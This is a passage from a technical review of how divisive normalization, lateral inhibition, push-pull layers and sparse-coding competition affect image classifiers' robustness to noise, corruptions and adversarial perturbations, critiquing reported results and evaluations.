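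Their denominator has no additive constant. At each position in the image, let M be the average activation across the filters, and let M_max be the largest such average anywhere in the image. The normalized activation of filter k is

$$z_k = \frac{y_k}{\sigma M_{\max} + (1-\sigma) M}$$

where σ, despite the letter, is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, which they set to 0.1. Dividing by the local average alone would amplify whatever happens in a blank patch of the picture. Say M is 0.1 in a patch of sky and M_max is 4 somewhere on an airplane. An activation of 0.2 in the sky would become 2 if only the local average counted, but with M_max in the mixture the denominator is 0.49 and the result is about 0.41.

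Multiplying a block's input by any positive number leaves its output unchanged, because the numerator and denominator scale together. This helps when the lighting changes, but it also makes faint inputs easier to attack with a fixed perturbation budget. If a perturbation δ fools the network on some input, δ/2 fools it on the same input at half the strength.

Next, a threshold keeps the top 20% of the normalized activations for each filter and each image and sets the rest to zero. During training, every modified block also adds a term to the loss that rewards a high average among the 10% most active filters at each position and penalizes, with a tenth of the weight, a high average among the others. Cekic and colleagues call the first part Hebbian, after the rule that neurons that fire together wire together, and the second anti-Hebbian. The aim is to produce a few strong activations instead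 of many weak ones.

They report accuracy under AutoAttack for an l-infinity budget of 2/255 and an l2 budget of 0.25. They also report results for versions of the network that each lack one component.

| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 (2022) | Clean images | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | AutoAttack, l-infinity 2/255 | AutoAttack, l2 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.5% | 26.6% | 10.4% | 13.9% |
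| All components | 87.3% | 64.0% | 21.5% | 27.6% |
| Without the Hebbian/anti-Hebbian loss | 89.7% | 50.4% | 8.8% | 11.7% |
| Batch normalization instead of divisive | 90.4% | 46.7% | 12.3% | 17.4% |
| Without the threshold | 89.9% | 37.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% |

The full network is about twice as robust as the ordinary one, but its clean accuracy is 5.2 points lower. Replacing divisive with batch normalization loses most of the gain, leaving 12.3% accuracy at 2/255, so the denominator evidently matters. But without the threshold, the network with divisive normalization and the Hebbian loss keeps only 3.7%, well below the ordinary network. This fits the argument about shared denominators, in which division alone preserves an attacker's relative changes and the denominator helps only when combined with a threshold. The table doesn't include the ordinary network with only divisive normalization added,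 so the separate effect of divisive normalization is unknown.

As expected, the full network tolerates random noise better than an attack. The noise column shows that it classifies 64% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which has an l2 length of about 5.5. An adversarial perturbation with a length of 0.25, about 22 times smaller, reduces accuracy to 27.6%.

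Cekic and colleagues found that gradient-free attacks gave the attacker no additional benefit, and concluded that gradient masking does not explain the robustness. This is decent evidence that fooling the network takes larger perturbations, rather than ones that are just harder to find, and AutoAttack is a far better test than the single gradient steps used on the saturating networks of 2017. Cekic and colleagues also ran an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. The average perturbation was larger for their network than for the ordinary one in all four norms they tried.

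They did not, however, describe an attack built for this layer. Such an attack would replace the threshold with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, so that activations just under the cutoff still guide the search. It might also brighten one position to raise M_max and weaken the activations everywhere else. Either technique could lower the 21.5%.

The budget of 2/255 is a quarter of the 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues used. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so the network's robust accuracy at 8/255 cannot exceed 21.5% and may be close to zero. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had the same clean accuracy, 87.3%, and kept 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, although it was wider, had a different design, and faced PGD, not AutoAttack. Testing only at 2/255 also omits a useful check for masking, which is to raise the budget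 step by step and confirm that accuracy falls to zero.

*Layerwise Hebbian/anti-Hebbian (HaH) Learning In Deep Networks* (2022), a workshop paper by the same three researchers, added two experiments. The first varied the number of modified blocks from zero to six, the most the researchers managed to train. Each added block made the network more robust but slightly less accurate on clean images. The second compared the network with a VGG-16 adversarially trained at 8/255 on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog.

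| Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (2022) | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Hebbian/anti-Hebbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 32.4% | 74.2% | 64.7% |
| Fog | 64.5% | 29.7% | 63.3% |
| Contrast | 23.0% | 18.0% | 76.3% |
| Average over all corruptions | 53.0% | 63.1% | 67.7% |

The denominator cancels changes of scale, which readily explains the result in the contrast row. That row also accounts for a good part of the lead on the average. The paper compares against adversarial training only on corruptions and gives no figure for the adversarially trained network under attack, where that network would be expected to win easily.

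### Batch normalization

The ordinary VGG-16 in these experiments used batch normalization, which may have made the baseline unusually fragile. During training, batch normalization subtracts each channel's average over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation. It makes deep networks faster and easier to train. Layer normalization computes the same two statistics over all the channels of one image, group normalization over groups of those channels, and instance normalization over each channel separately.

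*Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) compares networks trained with and without each of these. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results for ordinary training, with accuracy under PGD at an l2 budget of 0.25.

| Normalization (2020) | VGG-16, clean | VGG-16, PGD | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
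| None | 91.9% | 34.0% | 92.2% | 29.2% |
| Batch | 93.7% | 28.6% | 95.6% | 9.2% |
| Instance | 90.7% | 13.4% | 93.4% | 10.8% |
| Layer | 92.5% | 28.9% | 90.4% | 7.2% |
| Group | 92.8% | 26.7% | 92.6% | 6.4% |

Every variant made both networks easier to attack, sometimes without improving clean accuracy. Batch normalization also made a ResNet-50 easier to attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Under the same attack, the network kept 19.5% accuracy with batch normalization and 28.0% without normalization. Benz and colleagues got similar results with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which optimizes the difference between logits.

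In Cekic and colleagues' ablation, part of the gap between their network and the two versions with batch normalization may therefore come from removing batch normalization from the early blocks, rather than from what replaced it. A network with no normalization in those blocks would have shown how much, but their table doesn't include one. Removing batch normalization altogether raised robust accuracy by about a fifth in Benz and colleagues' VGG-16, whereas Cekic and colleagues' Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network roughly doubled it, so the removal probably doesn't explain the whole gain. This comparison is rough because the two papers used different attacks and training recipes.

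After training, batch normalization uses averages and standard deviations stored from the training images. It subtracts one constant and divides by another, and both can be folded into the weights and bias of the neighboring convolution without changing the function an attacker faces. Batch normalization must therefore harm robustness through the weights that training finds with its help.

Benz and colleagues attribute the harm to non-robust features, patterns that predict the label in ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse. As evidence, they measured how closely the loss gradient at an image matches the gradient at a slightly perturbed copy. Networks with batch normalization had a markedly lower match throughout ordinary training, but batch normalization made little difference in adversarial training. A lower match would normally hinder gradient attacks, yet the attacks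 succeeded more often on the ordinarily trained networks with batch normalization, so weak attacks are unlikely to explain the gap.

In 2019, Galloway and colleagues found that removing batch normalization made networks more robust, and they blamed the vulnerability on a tilted decision boundary. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) built on this finding in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, but they suspected the stored statistics, because adversarial images shift the distribution of activations away from the one the statistics describe. They kept the trained weights and recomputed the statistics from the batch of attacked images. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.02, a 20-layer ResNet's accuracy under PGD rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, while its clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%.

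This change makes the denominator depend on the current input, as in divisive normalization, and changes the function the network computes. But it also makes the prediction for one image depend on the other images in its batch. All five attacks in the test use gradients, so the experiment can't distinguish a larger margin from a gradient that is less useful to the attacker.

Normalizing by the current activity can also make a network much more sensitive to small input changes. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that with batch normalization, the largest ratio of output change to input change can grow exponentially with the number of layers, even if every weight matrix is a pure rotation or reflection and there is no ReLU. The proof uses two nearly identical input matrices, one of which has a tiny component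 in a dimension that the other lacks. Dividing by the activity at each layer enlarges this component until it is as strong as the rest, while the other matrix still has nothing in that dimension.

The theorem shows that such weights exist, but not that training finds them, and a large worst-case ratio does not prove that the boundary is near any particular image. Soleymani and colleagues tested the theorem's main prediction on networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Noise that added new dimensions to an image reduced accuracy much more sharply than equally strong noise confined to the dimensions the image already had. The noise was random, so an attacker who searched for the faint dimensions would presumably do more damage with less noise.

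*Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) keeps the normalization formula but replaces the batch's sample means and variances with James–Stein estimates, which pull noisy estimates closer together to reduce their total error. It proves that these estimates remain better than the ordinary ones when an attacker perturbs the data. Smaller errors in the statistics do not guarantee a larger distance to the decision boundary, and the paper states that it did not aim for an estimator insensitive to attacks.

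### Other divisive layers, mostly tested on corruptions

Several groups have built layers closer to the physiological formula, but few designed them to resist attacks. Miller, Chung and Miller (2022), in *Divisive Feature Normalization Improves Image Recognition Performance in AlexNet*, arranged the channels of each convolutional layer along a line and let nearby channels suppress one another more than distant ones, with learned parameters. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet generally rose by one or two percentage points, but the improvement was inconsistent when the method was combined with layer normalization. The reported gains are for ordinary test images, without corruptions or attacks.

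In *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions*, Cirincione, Verrier and colleagues (2022) put divisive normalization into a front end that imitates V1. Their network kept 99% of the standard model's accuracy on clean images and did 18% better, in relative terms, on corrupted ones. They claim robustness to common corruptions, not to adversarial attacks.

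Hernández-Cámara and colleagues added four divisive normalization layers to a standard segmentation network, which labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, sky and so on. The layers increased the network's parameters by 1.8%. Each layer pools over a 3 by 3 neighborhood, with all exponents set to 1 to keep training stable. They tested the network on fog, darkness, altered contrast and computer-generated scenes, but not on adversarial perturbations. It did better than the standard network in every condition, with the largest gains at low luminance and low contrast.

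A divisive normalization layer's Jacobian is largest when the scene is dim or low in contrast. The higher gain recovers the outlines of a car in fog, but it also amplifies an attacker's perturbation by the same factor.

Puranik, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Robustness via Tilted Exponential Layer*, did run some attacks. Their layer follows on from the Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network, and Madhow is an author of both. It replaces the first layer of a VGG-16 and swaps batch normalization for

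$$z_i = \frac{e^{t a_i}}{\sum_j e^{t a_j}}$$

where a_i is the match between the input and filter i, and t, the tilt, sets how strongly large activations suppress small ones. This is a shared denominator over exponentiated activations, with no constant. Adding the same amount to every a_i leaves the output unchanged, just as multiplying every activation by the same factor does in the Hebbian/anti-Hebbian blocks. The training loss rotates the filters toward the inputs they already match best, and designers can use a lower tilt at test time than in training to allow for noise.

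Without augmented training data, the layer improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 under noise, other common corruptions and what Puranik and colleagues call mild adversarial perturbations. Adding adversarial training or data augmentation raised accuracy further. They also report that their best versions substantially outperform the Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network. Neither the result for mild perturbations nor the one at a budget of 2/255 shows what happens at 8/255.

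Their argument for why the layer should help considers two filters, for which the first output is a sigmoid of t(a₁ − a₂). A sigmoid is nearly flat when its input is large. With t = 1, its slope is 0.25 when the activations are equal and about 0.007 when a₁ exceeds a₂ by 5, so a perturbation changes the output less when the activations are further apart. The calculation is correct, but it repeats the reasoning behind the saturating networks of 2017. Raising t to 10 makes the slope at a difference of 5 almost zero, but the two outputs still swap order when a₁ = a₂. Reaching that point from a difference of 5 takes a change of 2.5 in each activation, whatever the value of t.

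Training is the part of the method that could increase the margin, if it makes the lead larger relative to how much an attacker can change it through the filters. Every filter in the layer has unit length, so an l2 perturbation of length ε at the layer's input can change a single activation by at most ε and the difference between two activations by at most 2ε. If training under this constraint produces a lead of 5, an attacker therefore needs an l2 perturbation of at least 2.5 at the layer's input to make the two filters change places.

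## Surround suppression and lateral inhibition

Divisive normalization scales a unit's response down, whereas lateral inhibition in its simplest form subtracts from it. If a unit computes y₁ = x₁ − 0.5x₂, its response is 0.2 when its drive x₁ is 1 and its neighbor x₂ is at 1.6. If x₂ rises to 3, the result is −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. Division can't reduce a positive drive to zero. Subtraction also leaves an active unit's sensitivity to its own drive at 1, however active its neighbors are, while a normalized response becomes less sensitive as its pool becomes more active.

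In surround suppression, units that prefer the same feature at neighboring positions suppress one another. Inhibition can also act between different features at one position. *Biologically Inspired Semantic Lateral Connectivity for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) connects a network's filters in a "Mexican hat" profile, with excitation at the center and inhibition around it. These connections made several lightweight networks more accurate without adding trainable parameters.

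A designer also has to choose between a single pass and a loop. Le (2015), in *Sparse Code Formation with Linear Inhibition*, uses a single pass:

$$h_i = \max\Big(0,\; z_i - \sum_{j\neq i} I_{ji}\, z_j\Big)$$

Here z_i is a feature's activation, and the weight I_ji grows with the correlation between features i and j. With 1,600 features, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 74.0% to 76.0%. Le tested only ordinary accuracy. In a feedback loop, the neighbors' already suppressed responses inhibit each feature, and activity changes until it reaches a steady state. Le avoided such a loop because each layer would need several iterations to settle.

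### When the inhibition is linear

Let W hold a layer's filters, K describe which units inhibit which, and β set the strength. Without a ReLU, single-pass inhibition is

$$y = (I - \beta K)\,W x = W' x, \qquad W' = (I - \beta K)W$$

This is an ordinary linear layer with weights W′, so a network that uses W′ without inhibition computes the same function and has the same decision boundaries, gradients and adversarial examples. In a convolutional network, the filters in W′ cover a larger area than those in W, but choosing larger filters would have the same effect.

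A linear loop doesn't escape this either. If the layer repeats y ← Wx − Gy, where G holds the inhibitory weights, it settles when y = Wx − Gy, which gives

$$y = (I + G)^{-1} W x$$

The loop converges if all eigenvalues of G are smaller than 1 in magnitude. If two units inhibit each other with weight 0.5 and receive drives of 1 and 0.8, a single pass gives responses of 0.6 and 0.3, and the loop settles at 0.8 and 0.4. The loop doubles the difference between the units, from 0.2 in the drives to 0.4 in the responses, but a classifier that picks the larger response still changes its answer when the two drives are equal. An l-infinity attacker must therefore change each drive by 0.1 whether the network uses the loop, a single pass or no inhibition.

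If a ReLU comes only after single-pass inhibition, the result is an ordinary ReLU layer with weights W′. If it comes only before, the inhibition can be folded into the next layer's weights, unless pooling or another nonlinear step lies in between. Inhibition lets a layer compute something that one ordinary layer can't when the units rectify both before and after it, when rectification happens inside the recurrent loop, or when the layer divides or applies a threshold between the filters and the inhibition. Even then, a deeper ReLU network could often compute the same function.

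Rectification inside the loop creates a zone in which small changes have no effect. With the same mutual inhibition and drives of 1 and 0.4, the second unit's net input is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so it stays silent until its drive exceeds half the first unit's drive. An attacker can reach that point by raising the second drive and lowering the first by about 0.067 each. Once the second unit is active, its response grows by 1.33 for every unit increase in its drive, compared with 1 without inhibition.

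### What a center-surround filter passes

Surround suppression compares each position with its surroundings. Along one row of pixels, a simple version is

$$y_i = x_i - \frac{\beta}{2}\,(x_{i-1} + x_{i+1})$$

Lateral inhibition scales a wave cos(ωi), where ω is its spatial frequency, by 1 − β cos ω. With β = 0.8, a uniform pattern keeps 0.2 of its strength because the neighbors cancel most of it. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel grows by a factor of 1.8 because subtracting a neighbor of the opposite sign adds to the response.

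This is a problem for a defense because neighboring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, while an attacker can freely alternate the sign of a perturbation from one pixel to the next. For example, an alternating perturbation of ±8/255 on a uniform patch of brightness 0.5 is about 6% as strong as the patch. The filter reduces the patch to 0.1 and amplifies the perturbation to ±0.056, which is 56% as strong. The recurrent version has gains of about 0.56 for the patch and 5 for the perturbation, which is the same ninefold ratio.

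Later layers can reweight these patterns, so the filter alone doesn't determine the decision boundary. But a network trained on clean images probably relies more on fine detail when its first layer amplifies it.

Many center-surround filters use a difference of Gaussians, so the center is itself a small blur. Suppose the center averages three pixels with weights ¼, ½ and ¼, and the filter subtracts 0.8 times the average of the four pixels on each side. This filter removes the alternating pattern entirely. A uniform pattern keeps 0.2 of its strength, and a wave that repeats every four pixels keeps 0.5. An attacker would therefore switch to slower waves, and a gradient attack would find them without being adapted to the filter.

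Random noise contains all spatial frequencies, so a blur removes much of it. This is a reason to expect such layers to do better on noisy images than on adversarial ones.

### Random noise

Strisciuglio, Lopez-Antequera and Petkov (2019), in *A Push-Pull Layer Improves Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, copied a form of inhibition in which a V1 neuron responds to one pattern and receives suppression from the same pattern with light and dark exchanged. Their layer computes

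$$P(x) = \Theta(k * x) - \alpha\,\Theta(-k_{\uparrow h} * x)$$

where Θ is the ReLU and * is convolution. The "push" filter k is learned. The "pull" filter is its negative, enlarged by a factor h, so the layer has no additional parameters. The main experiments use α = 1 and h = 2.

All of the layer's nonlinear behavior in the main experiments comes from comparing the filter with a larger copy of itself. Without the enlargement (h = 1) and with α = 1, the two terms would be max(0, a) and max(0, −a). Their difference is a, so the layer would be an ordinary linear convolution.

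A push-pull layer replaced the first layer of a 28-layer wide residual network, which was then trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. The push-pull network reached 95.9% accuracy on clean images, and the ordinary network reached 96.1%. Under Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.005, their accuracies were 63.2% and 48.6%. This noise has a standard deviation of about 0.07, more than twice the largest change an attack can make to a pixel value at 8/255, but its signs are random. On CIFAR-100, the layer helped at moderate noise levels and slightly reduced accuracy at the two highest, where both networks scored below 4%. These tests used noise and altered contrast, not adversarial attacks.

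The later *PushPull-Net* (Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues, 2024) puts a similar layer at the start of a ResNet-50. Trained with PRIME data augmentation, it reached a mean corruption error of 49.95% (lower is better) on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with corrupted images. This benchmark also measures robustness to common corruptions rather than to adversarial attacks.

*Surround Modulation* (Hasani, Soleymani Baghshah and Aghajan, 2019) uses fixed excitatory and inhibitory connections between a unit and its surroundings, so the inhibition acts between positions. Hasani and colleagues report better performance and faster training. A NeurIPS reviewer (2019) called the method an extremely simple linear filter with a difference-of-Gaussians kernel. The reviewer had substantial doubts about the reported accuracy and robustness, partly because the comparison used an architecture Hasani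 and colleagues had designed, on what seemed to be their own 100-class variant of ImageNet.

Seven years later, Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, tested the filter again while studying a more elaborate rule. Theirs is based on the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid in which each cell switches on or off depending on how many of its eight neighbors are on. For each unit, the rule averages the eight neighbors in the layer's input, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Call this average m. In the convolutional version, the output is

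$$y = (1 - z)\,B(m) + z\,S(m)$$

where z is the unit's activation on the same scale. The "survival" function S peaks when m is 3/8, and the "birth" function B when m is 5/8. The output's sensitivity to z is S(m) − B(m), so a unit passes on little of its own activation where the two functions are nearly equal. The rule has no learned parameters. Cohen and Gilmore call it lateral inhibition in a broad sense, since the birth function also excites units.

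They trained small convolutional networks on clean MNIST digits and tested them with Gaussian, photon-counting and black-or-white pixel noise. As controls, they replaced the rule with blurs that mix a local average into the layer's output.

| Convolutional network on MNIST (2026) | Clean images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 98.9% | 76.4% |
| Game of Life rule | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| Blur of the layer's input, weight 0.9 | 98.8% | 87.2% |
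| Blur of the layer's input, weight 0.95 | 97.9% | 90.9% |
| Blur of the layer's output, weight 0.95 (one network) | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Difference-of-Gaussians surround filter | 99.1% | 86.7% |

The surround filter recovers about two-thirds of the rule's gain, and a strong input blur recovers nearly all of it. Averaging the input is therefore enough to produce most of the noise resistance, without inhibition or a Game of Life rule.

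The gain also depends on the network. A wide residual network gained 6.3 points on noisy CIFAR-10 images (95% interval 4.4 to 8.3). Among fully connected networks given the same amount of training, the one without the rule was more robust to noise (97.1% against 85.2%). Cohen and Gilmore chose the rule and other settings during development without holding out a separate evaluation set, so gaps of a few points between variants deserve little weight.

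### Occlusion and pasted patches

Montobbio, Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues (2019), in *KerCNNs*, wanted a network to fill in shapes that something partly covers. Their lateral connections come from the filters themselves. Two filters that overlap strongly get a strong connection, and a sigmoid followed by normalization makes all the weights positive. After the usual filters and ReLU, the layer repeats

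$$h^{t} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(K * h^{t-1} + h^{t-1}\right)$$

for a fixed number of steps. Activity spreads from each unit to similar units, so this is lateral excitation, the opposite of inhibition. The updates are also linear. Running the layer for three time steps, for example, applies the matrix ((I + K)/2)² to the activations, which a single convolution with a larger fixed kernel could do in one pass.

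Montobbio and colleagues trained two-layer networks on clean images and tested them on images partly covered by four smooth, randomly placed patches, images with strips shifted by a few pixels, and FGSM adversarial examples.

| Test of KerCNNs (2019) | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, best KerCNN | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, best KerCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.1% | 99.1% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
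| Patches, standard deviation 15 pixels | 25.7% | 52.5% | 22.9% | 23.6% |
| Strips shifted by up to 2 pixels | 61.1% | 85.5% | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.15 (MNIST) or 0.015 (CIFAR-10) | 38.1% | 69.2% | 10.8% | 25.6% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.25 (MNIST) or 0.025 (CIFAR-10) | 14.8% | 20.2% | 2.9% | 13.5% |

The lateral connections doubled accuracy on partly covered digits but raised it by less than a point on partly covered photographs. On the same photographs, they raised accuracy against FGSM with a budget of 0.015 by about 15 points. Robustness to one of these alterations therefore does not reliably predict robustness to the other, even within one network design.

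The table also somewhat overstates the KerCNNs' advantage. For each row, Montobbio and colleagues report results from the number of steps that worked best on that alteration, and the best choice on MNIST ranged from two steps in one layer to six in both. They point out that networks with two or three steps in each layer beat the ordinary network in practically all the tests, so this selection doesn't fully explain the gain, though it does affect its size.

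Cohen and Gilmore pasted a bright square at a random position in MNIST digits. Squares up to 6 by 6 pixels changed fewer than 7% of correct answers, with or without their rule. A 10 by 10 square changed 17.0% of correct answers with the rule and 21.3% without it. The square had a fixed appearance and a random position, whereas an attacker would optimize both.

Another of their experiments suggests which pixels such an attacker might target. They replaced the digit's pixels with random noise in one test and an equal number of background pixels in another.

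| Accuracy on MNIST (2026) | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the digit's pixels | 60.5% | 74.4% |
| Noise on as many background pixels | 96.3% | 67.0% |

The rule makes the network rely on the digit and mostly ignore the background, as a person would want. It also makes the network more fragile to changes in the digit. Much of the random noise added to a whole image falls on the background, where it has little effect, but an attacker can concentrate the perturbation on the digit.

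### Attacks that use the gradient

FGSM is the only optimized attack in Montobbio and colleagues' tests. On MNIST, the ordinary network's accuracy rises from 13.8% to 14.8% when the attack budget increases from 0.2 to 0.25. A larger budget can't raise a network's true robust accuracy, so FGSM's single step was missing adversarial examples. The paper's example images show attacks on the ordinary network. If the tests reused such images, the KerCNNs faced only a black-box attack.

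The layer's averaging is smooth and linear, so there is no particular reason to suspect gradient masking. The gain against FGSM may well reflect a somewhat larger margin. But the best KerCNN keeps only 13.5% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.025, and PGD would probably remove most of that.

In a University of Twente thesis, *Robust training using a push-pull inhibition layer for adversarial robustness*, Navarro Di Pasquale (2022) combined the push-pull layer with adversarial training and tested it under various attacks and threat models. Navarro Di Pasquale concludes in the abstract that the layer's resistance to corruptions carries over to adversarial examples, but the abstract does not name the attacks or report accuracy. Adversarial training also makes ordinary networks more robust, so isolating the layer's effect would require comparing adversarially trained networks with and without it under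 the same strong attack.

Cohen and Gilmore report no optimized attack on their networks, and an optimized attack on the convolutional version would need to be designed carefully. That version's first layer subtracts the median from each image channel and divides by the largest deviation from it. The gradient computation treats both statistics as constants, although they change with the image. Along the direction that changes an image's contrast, the resulting derivative had an error of 3.6 to 6.6 times the true value. Using the exact derivative removed this error, but along a random direction the exact derivative also disagreed with the measured change in output, because many pixels tie for the median and the function has a kink there.

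Cohen and Gilmore checked these gradients to map which pixels matter to the network. The approximate and exact maps ranked pixels almost identically, with a correlation of 0.95 to 0.97. This agreement is weaker evidence that the approximate gradients work for attacks, because the maps ignore the gradient's sign, which an l-infinity attack depends on. PGD run on the network's default gradient could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the decision boundary.

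The same first layer makes faint images easier to attack with a fixed budget, as the Hebbian/anti-Hebbian blocks do, and this weakness doesn't depend on gradients. Dividing by the largest deviation stretches even a faint image to full contrast, so the MNIST network still recognized 80% of digits whose contrast had been cut to 0.00001. At that contrast, a perturbation far below 8/255 could replace the digit altogether.

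## Sparse coding through competition between units

In sparse coding, the designer doesn't choose which units inhibit one another. The inhibition follows from an objective, which is to reconstruct the image accurately with little total activity. Paiton and colleagues write this objective as an energy to be minimized for each image:

$$E(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|s - \Phi a\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

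Here s is the image as a list of pixel values, and the columns of the matrix Φ are the dictionary elements, each a small picture. The coefficient a_i is the activity of unit i and sets how much of element i goes into the reconstruction Φa. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes total activity in proportion to λ, so a larger λ gives a sparser and less accurate code.

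The absolute value in the penalty produces exact zeros. The penalty grows at the same rate however small the coefficient is, so an element stays at zero unless activating it reduces the error faster than the penalty grows. A squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so it would leave most units slightly active.

LCA, Rozell and colleagues' recurrent network, finds this minimum. Each unit has an internal state u_k, comparable to a neuron's membrane potential, which changes over time according to

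$$\frac{du_k}{dt} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(b_k - \sum_{n \neq k} G_{kn}\,a_n - u_k\Big)$$

The drive b_k = Φ_k·s measures how well the image matches element k. The weight G_kn = Φ_k·Φ_n is the overlap between two elements, so each active unit inhibits the others in proportion to what they have in common. The term −u_k is a leak that stops the state from growing forever, and τ sets the speed. The unit's output is its state after a soft threshold:

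$$a_k = \begin{cases} u_k - \lambda & \text{if } u_k > \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This version allows only nonnegative activity. The residual, s − Φa, is the part of the image that the reconstruction misses. If the elements have unit length, then at rest every active unit's element has an overlap of exactly λ with the residual, and no silent unit's element has an overlap above λ. These are also the conditions for the minimum of E when activity can't be negative, so the network minimizes E by settling to rest.

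The network learns the dictionary without labels. After it encodes a batch of images, each dictionary element moves toward the residual in proportion to its unit's activity.

### Two overlapping elements

If two elements of unit length overlap by 0.6 and the image is an exact copy of the first, the drives are 1 and 0.6. With λ = 0.1, thresholding alone subtracts 0.1 from each drive and gives the code (0.9, 0.5). With competition, the first unit inhibits the second by 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The second unit's state falls to 0.06, which is below the threshold, so the code is (0.9, 0). This code has an energy of 0.095, compared with 0.24 for the code from thresholding alone, which also uses the second element even though the image doesn't need it.

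The network takes time to settle on its final code. When it starts from rest, the second unit briefly crosses the threshold before the first one silences it, so a simulation that stops too early can return a different code.

Now let an attacker raise the second drive by δ while holding the first at 1. The second unit's state becomes 0.06 + δ, and nothing changes until δ exceeds 0.04. Beyond that point both units are active and satisfy

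$$a_1 + 0.6\,a_2 = 0.9, \qquad 0.6\,a_1 + a_2 = 0.5 + \delta$$

which gives a₂ = (δ − 0.04)/0.64 and a₁ = 0.9 − 0.6a₂.

| Increase in the second drive (δ) | Code with thresholding alone | Code with competition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.90, 0.50) | (0.90, 0) |
| 0.04 | (0.90, 0.54) | (0.90, 0) |
| 0.1 | (0.90, 0.60) | (0.84, 0.09) |
| 0.2 | (0.90, 0.70) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| 0.4 | (0.90, 0.90) | (0.56, 0.56) |

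Once the second unit is active, its activation grows 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as fast as δ, compared with 1 times under thresholding alone. Its total change matches the change without competition when δ is about 0.11, and exceeds it for larger δ. Competition therefore removes small perturbations and amplifies larger ones.

Switching the second unit on takes a change to the image with an l2 length of at least 0.05, a twentieth of the image's length. The 0.04 is the encoder gap, which is defined in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* and used in formal guarantees. When the image equals one element and the overlap is o, the gap is λ(1 − o) and the slope beyond it is 1/(1 − o²). An overlap of 0.9 would shrink the gap to 0.01 and raise the slope to about 5.3, so competition protects the code less when the two elements are more alike.

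Whether the gap helps a classifier depends on how the classifier uses the code. If it picks the class with the larger response, its answer changes at δ = 0.4 with or without competition (last row of the table). If it instead picks the second class whenever the second response exceeds 0.6, an attacker starting from the image in the example needs δ = 0.1 without competition and about 0.42 with it. But for an image equal to the second element, an attacker who lowers only the second drive needs to reduce it by 0.3 without competition and by only about 0.22 with it. As with divisive normalization, competition moves the boundary away from the first class's images and toward the second's.

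Within the gap, a silent unit's derivative is exactly zero, so a gradient attack can cross the gap only indirectly, for instance when a step taken for another reason happens to push the unit past the threshold.

### The argument from response surfaces

Paiton and colleagues begin their case for robustness with the iso-response surface of a single unit, the set of images that all produce the same response. Most artificial units apply a pointwise nonlinearity, such as a ReLU or a sigmoid, only to their own weighted sum. A change to the image perpendicular to the weight vector, however large, does not affect that sum, so the surfaces are flat and perpendicular to the weight vector.

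With competition, an input change at right angles to one unit's weights usually alters the drive of some other unit, changing how strongly that unit inhibits the first. In the two-element example, a change that leaves the first drive at 1 and raises the second by 0.2 lowers the first unit's response from 0.9 to 0.75, whereas a ReLU unit in its place would respond as before. Restoring the response to 0.9 requires adding another 0.15 of the first element to the input. The surface of constant response therefore bends outward, away from the origin.

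Paiton and colleagues tested how general this is by training LCA networks with 512, 1,024 and 2,560 units on natural image patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They probed 100 units in each network with images from 600 planes per unit, or 54 million images per network. The surfaces bent outward in nearly all the planes that mattered for the data, and bent more in the larger networks.

A unit whose surfaces bend this way should be more selective, and Paiton and colleagues found that LCA units are. They compared LCA units with linear units that had identical weights, counting the natural image patches that drove each unit to at least half its maximum response. Fewer patches drove the LCA units that strongly, and those patches were closer to the unit's own weights.

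A unit's response is constant along an iso-response surface, so its gradient is perpendicular to that surface. An attack that follows the gradient of a pointwise unit moves the image parallel to the unit's weight vector. If the surface bends outward, the gradient points toward the weight vector, so the attack moves the image first toward that vector and then along it. Paiton and colleagues add that sparse coding places the weight vectors close to the data, where attacks begin. They therefore predict that an attacker who needs to activate an LCA unit must make the image look more like the unit's preferred feature.

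Competing units differ less from pointwise units than it sounds. The gradient of an active ReLU unit is its weight vector, so an attack on that unit already adds a copy of its preferred feature. With competition, the gradient also corrects for rival units. When both units in the example are active, the gradient of the first response is (Φ₁ − 0.6Φ₂)/0.64, so the attack also removes some of the second element. Whether a person can recognize the added feature depends on the dictionary, which would not change if the inhibition were switched off after training.

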